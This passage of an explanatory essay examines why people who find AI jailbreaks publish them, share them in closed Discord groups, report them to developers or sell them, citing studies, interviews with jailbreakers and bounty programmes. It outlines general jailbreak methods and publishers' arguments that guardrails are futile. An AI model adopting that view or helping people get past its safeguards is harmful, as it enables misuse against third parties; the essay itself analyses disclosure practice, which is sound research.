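# Why jailbreak communities publicize some exploits and withhold others

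## Who finds jailbreaks, and what they can do with them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block. Companies that build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a bomb. Many also add safety classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. Someone with a jailbreak gets past these safeguards by typing. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the usual form, in which the user wraps the forbidden request in additional text and the model answers a question it would otherwise refuse. According to Metz's *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (2023), the word comes from the tricks people used to put their own apps on iPhones.

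Whoever first finds a jailbreak can post it publicly, share it in a closed group, report it privately to the developer, or sell it. Only the developer, the company that trains or runs the model, can fix the failure, and only if it knows about it. Whether a jailbreak gets fixed therefore depends largely on what its discoverer decides to do, and most discoverers have no obligation to the developer.

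### How a jailbreak differs from a software bug

Jailbreaks fit poorly with the rough arrangement that security researchers settled on long ago for software flaws. Under that arrangement, the finder tells the maker privately, the maker ships a patch, and the finder then publishes the flaw and takes the credit.

Finding a jailbreak takes writing more than programming. Research at Wharton's Generative AI Labs suggests that models may give way to many of the persuasion tactics that influence people, according to Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary chatbot conversations, even in communities that exist for jailbreaking. Some methods are more technical. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI),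 a government body, developed one that refines attack text using only the model's responses, according to CNAS. But most jailbreaking requires only a chat window and some patience, which largely explains why the people who do it are so varied.

Jailbreaks are also harder to fix cleanly than ordinary software bugs. A programmer who learns of such a bug can usually find the faulty lines and change them, but no line of code in a language model lists the requests it refuses. Training gives the model only an approximate boundary between what it answers and what it refuses, and because no model generalizes perfectly from its training data, some wording will fall on the wrong side. Fixing a jailbreak means changing the model or its classifiers so that the jailbreak mostly stops working. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest public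 model. Anthropic responded by training a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the fix inconveniences customers who had never heard of the jailbreak, which a software patch normally doesn't do.

A jailbreak for one company's model may also work on another's. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a notice from the group at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists eight services vulnerable to one jailbreak and seven vulnerable to another, with almost identical wording each time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were on both lists. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, replied that it considered the matter a "traditional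 jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in its architecture. A discoverer who reports such a jailbreak privately to one developer leaves the others uninformed, while a public post informs all of them and everyone else at once.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

Many jailbreaks are narrow and work for only one forbidden request, or a few closely related ones. A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. The best-known example is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, from ChatGPT's early days. Users could attach the same text to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sex, and get a reply.

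Anthropic also draws a distinction among less serious jailbreaks. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it calls a jailbreak minor if it gets only those requests through. Anthropic judged Amazon's finding minor by this standard. It has an obvious interest in that verdict, but it does offer evidence. The Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one software flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration.

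People use "universal" to mean different things when they describe jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* applies it to a method that unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. CNAS proposes a scale that runs from jailbreaks that work on a single prompt, to those that work on many prompts in one field, to those that work on many prompts across several fields. A technique that unblocked all hacking requests but no biology requests would be universal in Anthropic's usage and in the middle of the CNAS scale. Neither usage depends on how many models are affected, so a universal jailbreak may work on only one chatbot.

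How rare universal jailbreaks are depends a lot on the target and on who is looking. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures) had produced no universal jailbreak of its latest defences. In April AISI found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. A universal jailbreak is valuable to bounty programmes, closed groups and criminals alike, so what its discoverer does with it matters more than what someone does with a trick that got a single mildly offensive reply.

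### The people who find them

Hobbyists are the most visible jailbreakers. In early 2023 Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student, set up a website called Jailbreak Chat, which gathered prompts from Reddit and other forums and let visitors add their own and vote on them. Albert told Metz that getting a forbidden answer was like a video game, "like you just unlocked that next level". Hobbyists also gather on Discord, a platform of semi-private chat servers. *PrompTrend* (2025), a tracking study, found that 42.9% of its jailbreaks first appeared there. Ordinary users jailbreak chatbots too. In a survey in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), 129 respondents said they had done so to explore a chatbot's limits, 121 for entertainment and 120 to get specific information, with some giving more than one reason.

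Other users write fiction with a chatbot, or keep up a long role-play with one of its characters, and use jailbreaks to prevent refusals over sex and violence. They care little about jailbreaks themselves and just want the story to continue. Their forums have drawn some academics into studying the subject. In an interview for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), one researcher described becoming interested after watching anonymous users discuss how to "tame" a humanlike social chatbot. The researcher's team then collected the discussions as data.

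A few prompt hackers have become well known, especially the pseudonymous Pliny the Liberator, who posts jailbreaks of new models on social media. In August 2025, Pliny got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models no later than the day after their release, and Dataconomy's *new openai models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) dates the jailbreak to the first day. Security professionals, including Amazon's researchers and AISI's testers, do similar work for pay, usually with a smaller audience. Journalists occasionally find jailbreaks too. In *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, Stokel-Walker (2026) describes how a long conversation led an older Claude model to draft an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting.

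Criminals also use jailbreaks. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports on a Russian-speaking actor called Trim who built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. A criminal may have copied a jailbreak from a hobbyist's post rather than discovered it. The other groups overlap too, since a professional tester may also spend time with hobbyists on Discord.

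### Four choices

Publishing a jailbreak earns the discoverer a reputation and help from strangers, who test the prompt and improve it. The discoverer also risks a quick fix, misuse by some of those strangers, and the loss of an account. OpenAI told Metz that it warns or suspends users who keep prompting against its policies, and may ban them. Publishing can also cost the discoverer money. OpenAI opened a $500,000 red-teaming challenge alongside GPT-OSS, and Dataconomy judged that Pliny's decision to post publicly probably hurt any claim on it. The developer learns of a published jailbreak by reading the post, as everyone else does. In 2023, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reshared one of Albert's posts.

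A closed group is an invitation-only or unadvertised channel whose members share jailbreaks only with each other. Secrecy gives the discoverer something to trade, and members hope it keeps the jailbreak working. But any member can leak the jailbreak, and while it stays secret, anyone else who finds the same flaw can exploit it. Jailbreaks that began on Discord took longer than others to reach other platforms, and *Do Anything Now* (2023), an early study of prompts in circulation, suggests that this may be intentional. The developer can learn of such a jailbreak only from a leak, someone reading the channel, or traces in its own records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 and gives jailbreak research as one reason.

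A private report goes to the developer or to a bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws. The discoverer may earn money and professional standing but gives up control, because a bounty usually comes with conditions on what the reporter may say and the company may be slow to act. In principle, the developer learns of the flaw straight away. Anthropic takes reports on Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for security reports. In its draft severity ratings, it gives a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret the lowest score for how easily an attacker could obtain it. A developer may not reply to a report, however. CERT Coordination Center notified most of the affected companies of its two jailbreaks on 6 March 2025 and went public on 25 April. It said in its notice that various companies had responded and altered their services, but of the seven companies with an entry, only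 DeepSeek has a statement on file.

Selling a jailbreak brings in money, but the seller risks prosecution, and a fix can suddenly make the product worthless. Some sellers make little effort to hide. According to Todd, in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals called Kriminal.ai shows up in Google searches and has a public page listing five price tiers. The security firm ThreatDown found that Kriminal.ai was reselling jailbroken access to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. A developer can learn about a jailbreak that is for sale from an investigation like ThreatDown's or by subscribing to the service.

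### Half-measures

Many discoverers compromise between publishing a jailbreak and withholding it, probably most often by posting a screenshot of the forbidden answer without the prompt. This earns them some of the reputation that publishing would and keeps the jailbreak out of other hands. But readers have to take the discoverer's word for it, since a screenshot is easy to fake and nobody else can repeat the result. The developer learns that something failed, on which model and on what subject. If it keeps records of conversations, it could try searching them for the answer in the screenshot.

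A discoverer can also describe the technique but withhold the wording. CNAS treats disclosing a prompt and disclosing a technique as different degrees of exposure, because a prompt works for anyone who can paste it, while a technique takes some work to apply. The amount of work varies, and a discoverer who has practised for months is a poor judge of what a beginner could reconstruct.

Discoverers can also report an exploit first and publish it once the developer has had a chance to act. Some bounty programmes make money from the delay. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 reports as public and 767 as hidden. Developers use the hidden reports to repair their models, and 0DIN also sells access to these privately submitted reports, which its customers can read hundreds of days before the public.

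### Where the camps disagree about facts

These people disagree partly about values, such as how much a company should decide what adults may read. But a surprising amount of their disagreement depends on facts that someone could in principle check.

It is unclear whether publishing a jailbreak stops it from working, though the argument for closed groups largely assumes that it does. In 2023 a prompt from Jailbreak Chat that worked on ChatGPT's original model worked only occasionally on the newer GPT-4, but the change of model alone could explain that. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek summary of an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, offers possible evidence against the assumption. According to the summary, a researcher reported a jailbreak called Inception to Anthropic, which marked it "resolved". The researcher tried the same prompts again shortly before Anthropic's stock-market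 listing in November 2026, and they still worked. This is one person's account, reported second-hand. One of the two jailbreaks in the CERT Coordination Center notice is also called Inception, and if they are the same, an outline of it had been public for a year and a half by then.

People also disagree about whether publicizing a jailbreak leads to fixes or restrictions. Those who publish tend to hope for fixes, while those who keep quiet fear that models will refuse more of everyone's requests. Amazon's finding led to both, although Amazon had not posted it publicly. Anthropic built its new classifier, and US export controls led the company to take Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. By mid-June, the argument had widened to whether the government was creating unwritten rules for AI security research, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

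The remaining dispute is over whether developers find unreported jailbreaks anyway, through their own red teams, classifiers or stored conversations. If they usually do, secrecy gains a closed group a few weeks at most, and a private report mainly saves the company some time. If they usually don't, a developer's knowledge of its own model depends largely on outsiders' willingness to report what they find. The answer probably varies by model. GPT-OSS, for example, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it at home, and OpenAI has no record of what people type into those copies.

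## The case for publishing: reputation, play and open information

People who publish jailbreaks tend to publish their reasons too. They say that safeguards keep adults from asking reasonable questions, that users ought to know how weak the safeguards are, and that companies mostly fix what embarrasses them. Many would probably publish even without these reasons, because they enjoy it and others praise them for it.

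### What publishers believe

Alex Albert, the student behind Jailbreak Chat, made an early version of the case in an April 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Why "Jailbreaking" ChatGPT is a public service*. He believed that when OpenAI trained its models to avoid bad answers, it also made them blander and somewhat less capable. People who wanted medical or legal advice also ran into refusals, and with a jailbreak they could get an answer without paying for a doctor or lawyer. Another supposed benefit, Metz reports, was that a jailbroken ChatGPT wrote better imitations of Hemingway. Albert still thought models should refuse to help people kill each other or make illegal drugs, but he wanted users to have much more control over the large grey area that remains.

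In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), Pliny the Liberator called guardrails and content filters "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny thought removing them would serve freedom of information and might make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. Pliny also had a simpler reason: "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something."

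In December 2025, Pliny and a collaborator, John V, made the case on another podcast, Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*. They dismissed guardrails as security theatre that makes models worse and nobody safer. They also argued that locking down closed models is futile because open models are right behind them. A different interview with Pliny that month prompted the Canadian education writer Stephen Downes (2025), in *elder-plinius*, to pass on the question of whether guardrails censor the people who use AI as well as the AI.

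Albert wanted companies to keep some limits, but it is hard to publish a universal jailbreak that respects them. Albert posted a jailbreak on Twitter (now X) only after it had got a model to answer the worst questions in private tests, such as how to make a weapon. Someone who copied it to get franker medical advice could then also use it to ask about weapons. Publishing such tools was defensible only if the answers did little damage. Pliny doesn't face this conflict because Pliny wants the "chains" off altogether.

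Even people who like safeguards can accept the argument about what users deserve to know. Albert belonged to the "sunlight's the best disinfectant" camp, and didn't want a couple of hundred researchers inside AI labs to be the only people discussing how models fail. Too few people knew that jailbreaks existed, let alone what they implied about the limits society might want to place on AI. This argument was good in early 2023 but has weakened since, because a reader who has already seen a dozen chatbots jailbroken learns little from another. A public jailbreak is still informative when a company has just claimed that its new defences are very strong, since outsiders otherwise have only the company's word for it.

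Publishers who wanted companies to act could point out in 2023 that reporting privately offered them very little. On the morning of Albert's interview, OpenAI announced a bounty programme that excluded jailbreaks. Albert wondered whether the company wanted people to do this work for free, and concluded that it wasn't very worried yet. Public posts did get its attention. Albert was certain that OpenAI looked at Jailbreak Chat and used some of what it found there in training. OpenAI's Greg Brockman seemed pleased with this, writing that "Democratized red teaming is one reason we deploy these models." This doesn't prove that OpenAI would have ignored the same prompt in a private email, but a discoverer in 2023 could reasonably conclude that posting was more fun and at least as good a way to reach the company.

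### What the interviews found

Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, give the most detailed account of why people do this. They interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, when companies had hardly any formal teams for attacking language models. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

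Inie and colleagues asked participants to attack a model live on a shared screen, because skilled people often can't explain what they do in the abstract. They then tagged more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and sorted the tags into themes. This approach, which sociologists call grounded theory, builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing one chosen in advance. It can identify motives but is poor at measuring how common they are, so the researchers report numbers loosely, with "most" meaning more than half of the participants and "many" meaning seven to thirteen.

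Most participants attacked models in their own time, mainly because they found it interesting or cared about it. Most did it simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" said one. "It's just fun!" Curiosity also played a large part. One participant described wondering whether a model would do something and then losing an hour or two to trial and error.

Many participants also worried about AI, which the study counts as an intrinsic motive too. One objected to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believing that the company had its models under control, and wanted the public to understand that they "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Another was thinking of prompt injection, a related attack in which someone slips instructions into text that an AI product will read. This participant said there was no fix for it, so people needed to hear about it before they built products that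 it could break. That is a strong reason to publish, because it doesn't depend on the developer doing anything, and a private report wouldn't reach the thousands of other programmers who need the warning. But they can learn what they need to know, that the attack exists and roughly what it can do, without the exact wording of each new example.

Participants also had extrinsic motives, meaning they wanted something in return, and these were professional and social. Some did this work for a living. Others hoped to, and the participant who had lost those hours to trial and error said, "I want somebody to hire me to do this." Many mentioned the credit that comes from adding to a conversation or getting a reaction on social media. One had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. This didn't require bypassing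 any safeguards, which suggests that the audience was at least as interested in the jokes as in the security.

For some participants, publishing was part of the game rather than a decision they made after finding a jailbreak. A former improvisational comedian said that the play was "the whole cycle" of making something, posting it, seeing the response and answering it. Another participant, who estimated the active community at perhaps a dozen people on Twitter, compared the activity to improv, with everyone messing around with the same idea over and over. If people like this reported a jailbreak privately, they would lose much of what they came for, so a bounty would have to compensate them for the lost audience as well as their time.

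Participants freely borrowed each other's prompts but refused to take credit for other people's ideas. One interrupted the interview to insist that most of the examples in a well-known blog post had come from others. Professional red teams borrowed too. A member of one admitted that the team started with a careful academic framework but ended up doing what "every Twitter user" had been doing for months. Only one participant recalled any negative feedback about publishing, from a reader who complained that writing about jailbreaks was turning them into a craze.

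Inie and colleagues' findings apply only to people who publish. The researchers recruited from public discussions and defined red teaming in a way that requires people to share their results openly. Someone who kept a jailbreak for personal use was unlikely to be in the sample and would not have met the definition. The finding that participants meant no harm is also limited because, as the researchers concede, nobody was likely to confess to a crime in an interview. The interviews also took place when there was little money in jailbreaking and the community was, by one account, small enough to fit in a few group chats.

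The more recent *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* draws on 22 interviews with practitioners who build or reuse datasets of attacks, which developers run against their models to see how often the models fail. Some practitioners started, like the hobbyists, by watching jailbreaks in the wild, while others wanted to fill a technical gap or help with a regulatory requirement. Their training affected whether they saw the job as open-ended exploration or as sorting outputs into categories of harm. Unlike hobbyists, who are satisfied with almost anything surprising, dataset builders have to decide in advance what counts as a failure.

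Professional testers also use public jailbreaks. According to the 2026 study, one of four widely used datasets, BeaverTails, came partly from jailbreak prompt sets and community red teaming. This supports the publishers' claim to be useful even when the developer of the targeted model does nothing, because a prompt posted for fun may help test models released later.

### Alex Albert and Jailbreak Chat

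Albert started Jailbreak Chat out of irritation with Reddit, where good prompts sat among useless ones and disappeared into old threads. Albert first planned a separate section for each company's model, but dropped the idea after finding that the same jailbreaks, with slight changes, worked on all of them. Visitors could copy a prompt with one click, and their votes showed which ones still worked, so anyone who wanted to improve on the latest version knew where to find it. Albert thought this shared starting point was more valuable than the collection itself.

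The site also gave each jailbreak a score. Albert wrote about 50 questions, ranging from requests for a swear word to requests for serious violence, ran every jailbreak against them, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each answer was offensive. A jailbreak could therefore score very well by producing 50 nasty but useless answers. Albert found that jailbroken GPT-4 usually gave fairly shallow answers to dangerous questions, while Claude gave enough detail to shock Albert a little. The score would have missed this difference.

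People who disclose only part of a jailbreak usually post a screenshot and withhold the prompt. Albert instead published the prompt and kept the worst answers private. A typical post would show the model explaining how to turn everyone into paperclips, a standard joke in AI circles, even though the same prompt had produced much worse in testing. Albert considered this the responsible approach, and it did spare readers some unpleasant text, but anyone who wanted that text could use the prompt to get it. The mild examples also made the jailbreaks look trivial, and some people replied that they could easily get the paperclip answer themselves.

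During the interview, the host, Nathan Labenz, offered to put Albert in touch with people at Anthropic, who would want to hear about Claude. Less than three months later, Albert was working there. *Anthropic's first prompt engineer* (Albert, 2023) announced the move on 30 June. It is unclear whether Labenz's offer contributed to the hire. When Anthropic released Claude 3, Albert was leading its work with outside developers, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Interpreter*. The conference organiser AI Engineer lists Albert as the head of Claude Relations.

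Albert had said publicly that Claude gave more detailed harmful answers than GPT-4, and Anthropic hired Albert anyway, or perhaps partly for that reason. Ambitious students could conclude that publishing exploits might lead to a job. Albert had no doctorate and no job in security, but ran a website that was well known in a small field. Excellent private reports might have impressed OpenAI, but Anthropic would never have seen them.

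### Pliny the Liberator

Pliny has built a longer public career on jailbreaks without giving a real name. OpenAI introduced GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and at 2:29 p.m. Pliny posted a jailbreak for it on X, with the complete prompt. VentureBeat reports that until OpenAI patched it, anyone could paste the prompt into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray. Pliny usually announces a new model's "liberation" within hours or a day or so of its release.

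Pliny considers this a public service and says that most AI companies agree. As of that interview, none had banned Pliny, though several had sent warnings, and some had got in touch and been "quite impressed". Pliny argued that jailbreaking, though it may look dangerous, is the best chance of finding harmful flaws and patching them before they get out of hand. But Pliny also claimed in that interview that "none of my jailbreaks have ever been fully patched" and that a few retries or changed words would revive any of them. If that's true, publishing these jailbreaks has done little to get them patched. Pliny could reply that the purpose was always to show people that guardrails don't work, and that failed patches are more evidence of this. But then Pliny can't also take credit for making the models safer by getting them repaired.

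Pliny also runs a Discord community called BASI. VentureBeat dates its launch to May 2023, though a year later Pliny claimed to have been jailbreaking for only about nine months. BASI began with a handful of friends from Twitter who set each other challenges. By the end of 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to Latent Space, which names John V as a co-founder. The server is much closer to a public forum than to a closed group, and podcasts that interview Pliny tell listeners how to join. A group that large can't be expected to keep a secret, and Pliny says the aim is to teach.

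A smaller group called BT6 is harder to get into. It vets members, whom it calls operators, for skill and integrity, and has admitted 28 in two cohorts. It still insists on open results, and turns down work if it can't release the data. Pliny and John V have refused corporate jobs, and Pliny sat out a $30,000 Anthropic challenge in a dispute that was partly about open data. They would probably have been more flexible if they only wanted money or attention.

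Pliny's reputation has still brought in some money. In 2024 Pliny was doing contract work that included red teaming, and in June 2025 the venture capital firm a16z gave Pliny one of its grants for open-source AI. Radovanovic and Bornstein (2025), in *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation*, list eight recipients, including the makers of some widely used software and tests, and describe Pliny's subject as AI system boundaries and prompt engineering. a16z gets no stake in return for the grant. The announcement doesn't give the amount, which could have covered anything from a computer to several years of work.

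Pliny has also received favorable press coverage. VentureBeat called Pliny the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT and other leading models, and Intelligent Machines' podcast episode *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025) called Pliny the world's most prolific AI red teamer. This kind of attention matters more to someone with a pseudonym. Most security researchers can point to a degree or an employer to establish credibility, but Pliny, whose voice Latent Space disguised for the recording, can point only to public jailbreaks. A pseudonymous discoverer who reports everything in confidence is still protected by the pseudonym but has no public work to show strangers.

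### Why launch day matters

Among people who publish, most of the credit goes to whoever is first, and social media timestamps make it easy to tell who that was. Inie and colleagues note that by early 2023, public demonstrations of failure were appearing within hours of each major release. A new model gets the most press on its first day, when its developer has usually just described how safe it is. A jailbreak posted that afternoon contradicts the announcement while people are still reading it. Three weeks later, the same jailbreak will interest mainly other jailbreakers, several of whom may have posted their own by then.

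The hurry leaves people little time to test how far a jailbreak goes, so it makes sense to start by adjusting old methods, which often works. Albert was surprised that a slight variation on one of the earliest and simplest jailbreaks, which OpenAI had already fixed once, worked on GPT-4. Most of the amateur participants in Inie and colleagues' study spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attack.

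Launch days also give publishers a reason to withhold a jailbreak temporarily. If someone discovers a new method a week before a major release and posts it at once, the developer might have time to prepare, and few people would be watching, so it would often be better to wait. Outsiders can't easily tell how common this is, because a jailbreak saved for launch day looks the same as one found that morning.

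People who discover a jailbreak can get credit for it without revealing the method. According to Inie and colleagues, most of the community's knowledge circulated as screenshots scattered around the internet. Screenshots are good for getting attention because any reader can see that a chatbot has said something it shouldn't, and few want to try the jailbreak themselves. But screenshots are easy to fake, so they probably favour people with established reputations. Readers who have seen Pliny's prompts work many times will believe the next screenshot, while a newcomer may have to publish the prompt to be believed.

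Discoverers also need other discoverers to respect their claims, and they mostly seem to. Before building on a jailbreak of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Albert asked permission from the student who had found it. The system is much like academia, where researchers share results in exchange for credit and race to be first, and a few get very good jobs as a result. Most of BASI's 40,000 members won't get a grant or an offer from Anthropic, but the hobby is free and enjoyable, so amateurs have reason to take part even if those rewards are unlikely.

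### Who else can use a published jailbreak

One objection to publishing is that criminals can use a posted prompt too, however harmless the poster's motives. Publishing makes the biggest difference to people who couldn't have found a jailbreak themselves, and Jailbreak Chat made it easy for them by letting users vote on prompts and copy them. Albert's standards added to the risk, because a jailbreak had to answer the most dangerous questions before Albert would post it on Twitter, so the ones that reached the largest audience were also the most capable. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, told Metz that most of what she saw was "playful hacker behavior", in a tradition that goes back to people who tricked the phone system into free calls in the 1950s, but that others could use jailbreaks less playfully.

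Albert replied that dedicated people could find much of this information online anyway. He is clearly right about many forbidden questions. Metz's article opens with ChatGPT refusing to explain how to pick a lock, but lock picking is a popular hobby with many instructional videos. Developers use the same argument when it helps their case. Anthropic called Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 minor partly on the grounds that weaker models could write the same code.

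Some of Inie and colleagues' participants similarly replied that much of the supposed harm affects only the person asking. One asked why anyone should care if someone gets a private chatbot to say something rude and nobody else sees it. This seems right about rudeness, but the participants also listed phone scams, bullying and automated hacking as possible harms, all of which affect other people.

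People who say "it's all online" are treating a jailbreak as a way of looking things up. That was roughly accurate in early 2023, when a jailbroken GPT-4 gave vague answers and a search engine might have done better. With a universal jailbreak, a more capable model will also do work, such as writing a program, debugging it and adapting it to a particular target. The Russian-speaking hacker who built a commercial tool on jailbroken Claude models could not have used a web page instead. Albert anticipated this, saying that GPT-5 could be "a whole different ballgame" and that publishers would probably need more discretion as models improved.

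For capable models, Pliny and John V's better reply is that open models will soon do the same things without a jailbreak. If so, safeguards on closed models only delay misuse, though a few months might be quite valuable to people fixing the software that attackers would target. One of Pliny's successes also weakens their case. Latent Space credits Pliny with predicting how attackers would use a jailbroken Claude in real attacks, 11 months before Anthropic disclosed a case. But if attackers benefited from a jailbroken Claude, one that refused would have hindered them, and it is difficult to see how its guardrails could be pure theatre.

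Neither side knows how many crimes began with a public post. The publishers have a much stronger argument for narrow jailbreaks and mildly embarrassing answers. But when they post the full prompt for a universal jailbreak of a leading model on the day the fewest defences are ready for it, they are relying on a claim of harmlessness that even Albert expected to stop being true.

The other weakness of publishing is that the exploits that get the most attention aren't necessarily the most severe. Albert said that "jailbreaks are the clickbait of the AI world", meaning that a shocking answer draws people in and they stay for the serious questions. No doubt some do, but the attention goes to whatever looks shocking in a screenshot. The games that participants described to Inie and colleagues included getting a model to recommend cannibalism, raise the dead or give a recipe for methamphetamine.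 Several participants doubted that the offensive outputs that drew the most press were the most harmful. A flaw that leaks a stranger's personal details once in every few hundred conversations may be much worse, even though a post about it would be dull.

Professional testers don't correct for this, because publicity influences them too. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* argues that current testing favours risks that are easy to measure, that regulators ask about, or that have already caused a public controversy. A discoverer who gets a chatbot to praise cannibalism on launch day may therefore influence what developers test for next, whether or not anyone would have acted on the chatbot's output.

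## The case for keeping a jailbreak within the group

Groups keep a jailbreak to themselves because their members use it and expect to lose it if too many other people find out about it. People who keep jailbreaks secret rarely explain their reasons in interviews, so their case is harder to find than that of people who publish. The best evidence comes from comments that researchers read on chat servers and from guides that role-players write for each other.

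### A tool people want to keep

People who use a jailbreak for a long role-play benefit from it for as long as it works, while those who post jailbreaks for credit get most of that credit within a day or two. If the developer fixes the jailbreak, the role-play users can't continue their story, and finding a replacement may take a while.

The case for withholding a jailbreak assumes that developers can fix the ones they hear about, and people who want more disclosure tend to agree. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. They therefore favor telling the company, while a role-player would keep the jailbreak private for the same reason. Pliny's claim that no fix has ever fully worked would, if true, undermine both positions.

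The longer a jailbreak would take to replace, the more reason there is to keep it secret. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that getting past safeguards against biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. A jailbreak that takes ten minutes to find is hardly worth hiding, but one that takes an expert seven hours might take an amateur weeks, if the amateur found it at all. So as safeguards improve, people who find jailbreaks have more reason to hide them, especially the ones developers most need to know about.

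Withholders also have some grounds to complain that most people who want jailbreaks never contribute any. In 2023, Reddit's forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks had about 13,500 members. Shen and colleagues' *Do Anything Now*, which collected prompts from that forum and 13 other sources, found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there, or about one member in 74. The researchers searched for posts in a standard format, so they probably missed some contributors, but most members had clearly come to get jailbreaks rather than share them. On one Discord server, three accounts supplied all 61 of the jailbreaks collected. If strangers' use of those jailbreaks leads to a fix, the three contributors lose many hours of work that the strangers never had to put in.

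A more public-spirited argument is that secrecy keeps dangerous jailbreaks away from criminals. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* warns academics that an unusually sophisticated published attack could do widespread harm before defences adapt. That's a decent reason not to publish, but it doesn't favour a closed group over a private report, which also keeps the jailbreak from the public and lets the developer fix it. People who choose the group generally want to keep using the jailbreak.

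### Why members are tempted to talk

A secret jailbreak creates a collective-action problem. Each member can gain by showing it off, but everyone loses if the developer then fixes it.

Suppose 50 people share a jailbreak that would last another ten weeks if kept private, and each would pay $5 a week to keep it. If one of them posts it and the developer fixes it immediately, the group loses $2,500 worth of use, but the poster loses only $50 of that. Anyone in the group who values a day of attention on X at more than $50 gains by posting.

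Larger groups also have more people who might talk. If each member has a probability *p* of leaking the jailbreak in any given week, independently of the others, then a group of *n* members keeps the secret for *t* weeks with probability (1 − *p*)^(*nt*). If *p* is 1%, a group of ten has about a 37% chance of keeping the secret for ten weeks, while a group of 50 has less than a 1% chance. The 1% is invented, and some members are much more discreet than others, but the formula is still a reason to keep the group small if secrecy matters.

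Members also watch each other. Someone who suspects that another member is about to post has little to lose by posting first, since the jailbreak probably won't last anyway and the earliest poster gets the credit. A rumour could therefore start a leak, much as it can start a bank run. The risk is especially high in the days before a major model release. The group has less to lose because the new model may stop the jailbreak from working anyway, and whoever posts it on launch day will get the largest audience.

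A member who tells no one can still endanger the jailbreak by using it too much, because each use leaves a trace in the developer's records. The group therefore has some reason to limit how many people it admits, even if all of them are discreet.

### How groups keep the secret

The simplest rule is to limit who gets in, and Discord makes this easy. People join servers through invitations or deliberate searches, and each server sets its own roles and rules, according to *A Party That Never Stops* (2025), a study of young people's friendships on the platform. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (2025), which examines how Discord communities handle reports of abuse, reports that users can also open private channels to selected people and exclude even the server's moderators. Moderators cannot see direct messages, and anyone can delete what they wrote.

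A jailbreak group can use these features to rank members by trust. Newcomers might see only old material, while the jailbreaks that still work stay in a channel for people who have been around for months or contributed something. This limits how much a new member can leak. It also gives whoever found a jailbreak a small audience that understands the achievement, which may satisfy some of the people who would otherwise post the jailbreak on X.

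Groups also ask members not to repost. Nothing enforces the request, but it can still work if most members want to keep using the jailbreak and need only a reminder that posting it could stop it from working. It does less to restrain members who care mainly about reputation.

Expulsion is the obvious punishment for leaking a jailbreak, but a weak one. The group has to work out who leaked it, which is difficult when everyone has the same text, and expelling that person doesn't undo the leak. A participant in *A Party That Never Stops* liked being able to "just join a different server with the same topic", and an expelled member can do the same. Expulsion probably deters only members who have friends in the group or who expect it to find better jailbreaks later.

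### How long secrets lasted in 2023

The most detailed evidence that these rules can work is now three years old. Shen and colleagues gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly from the labels users had given them. About a third of the jailbreaks came from six Discord servers.

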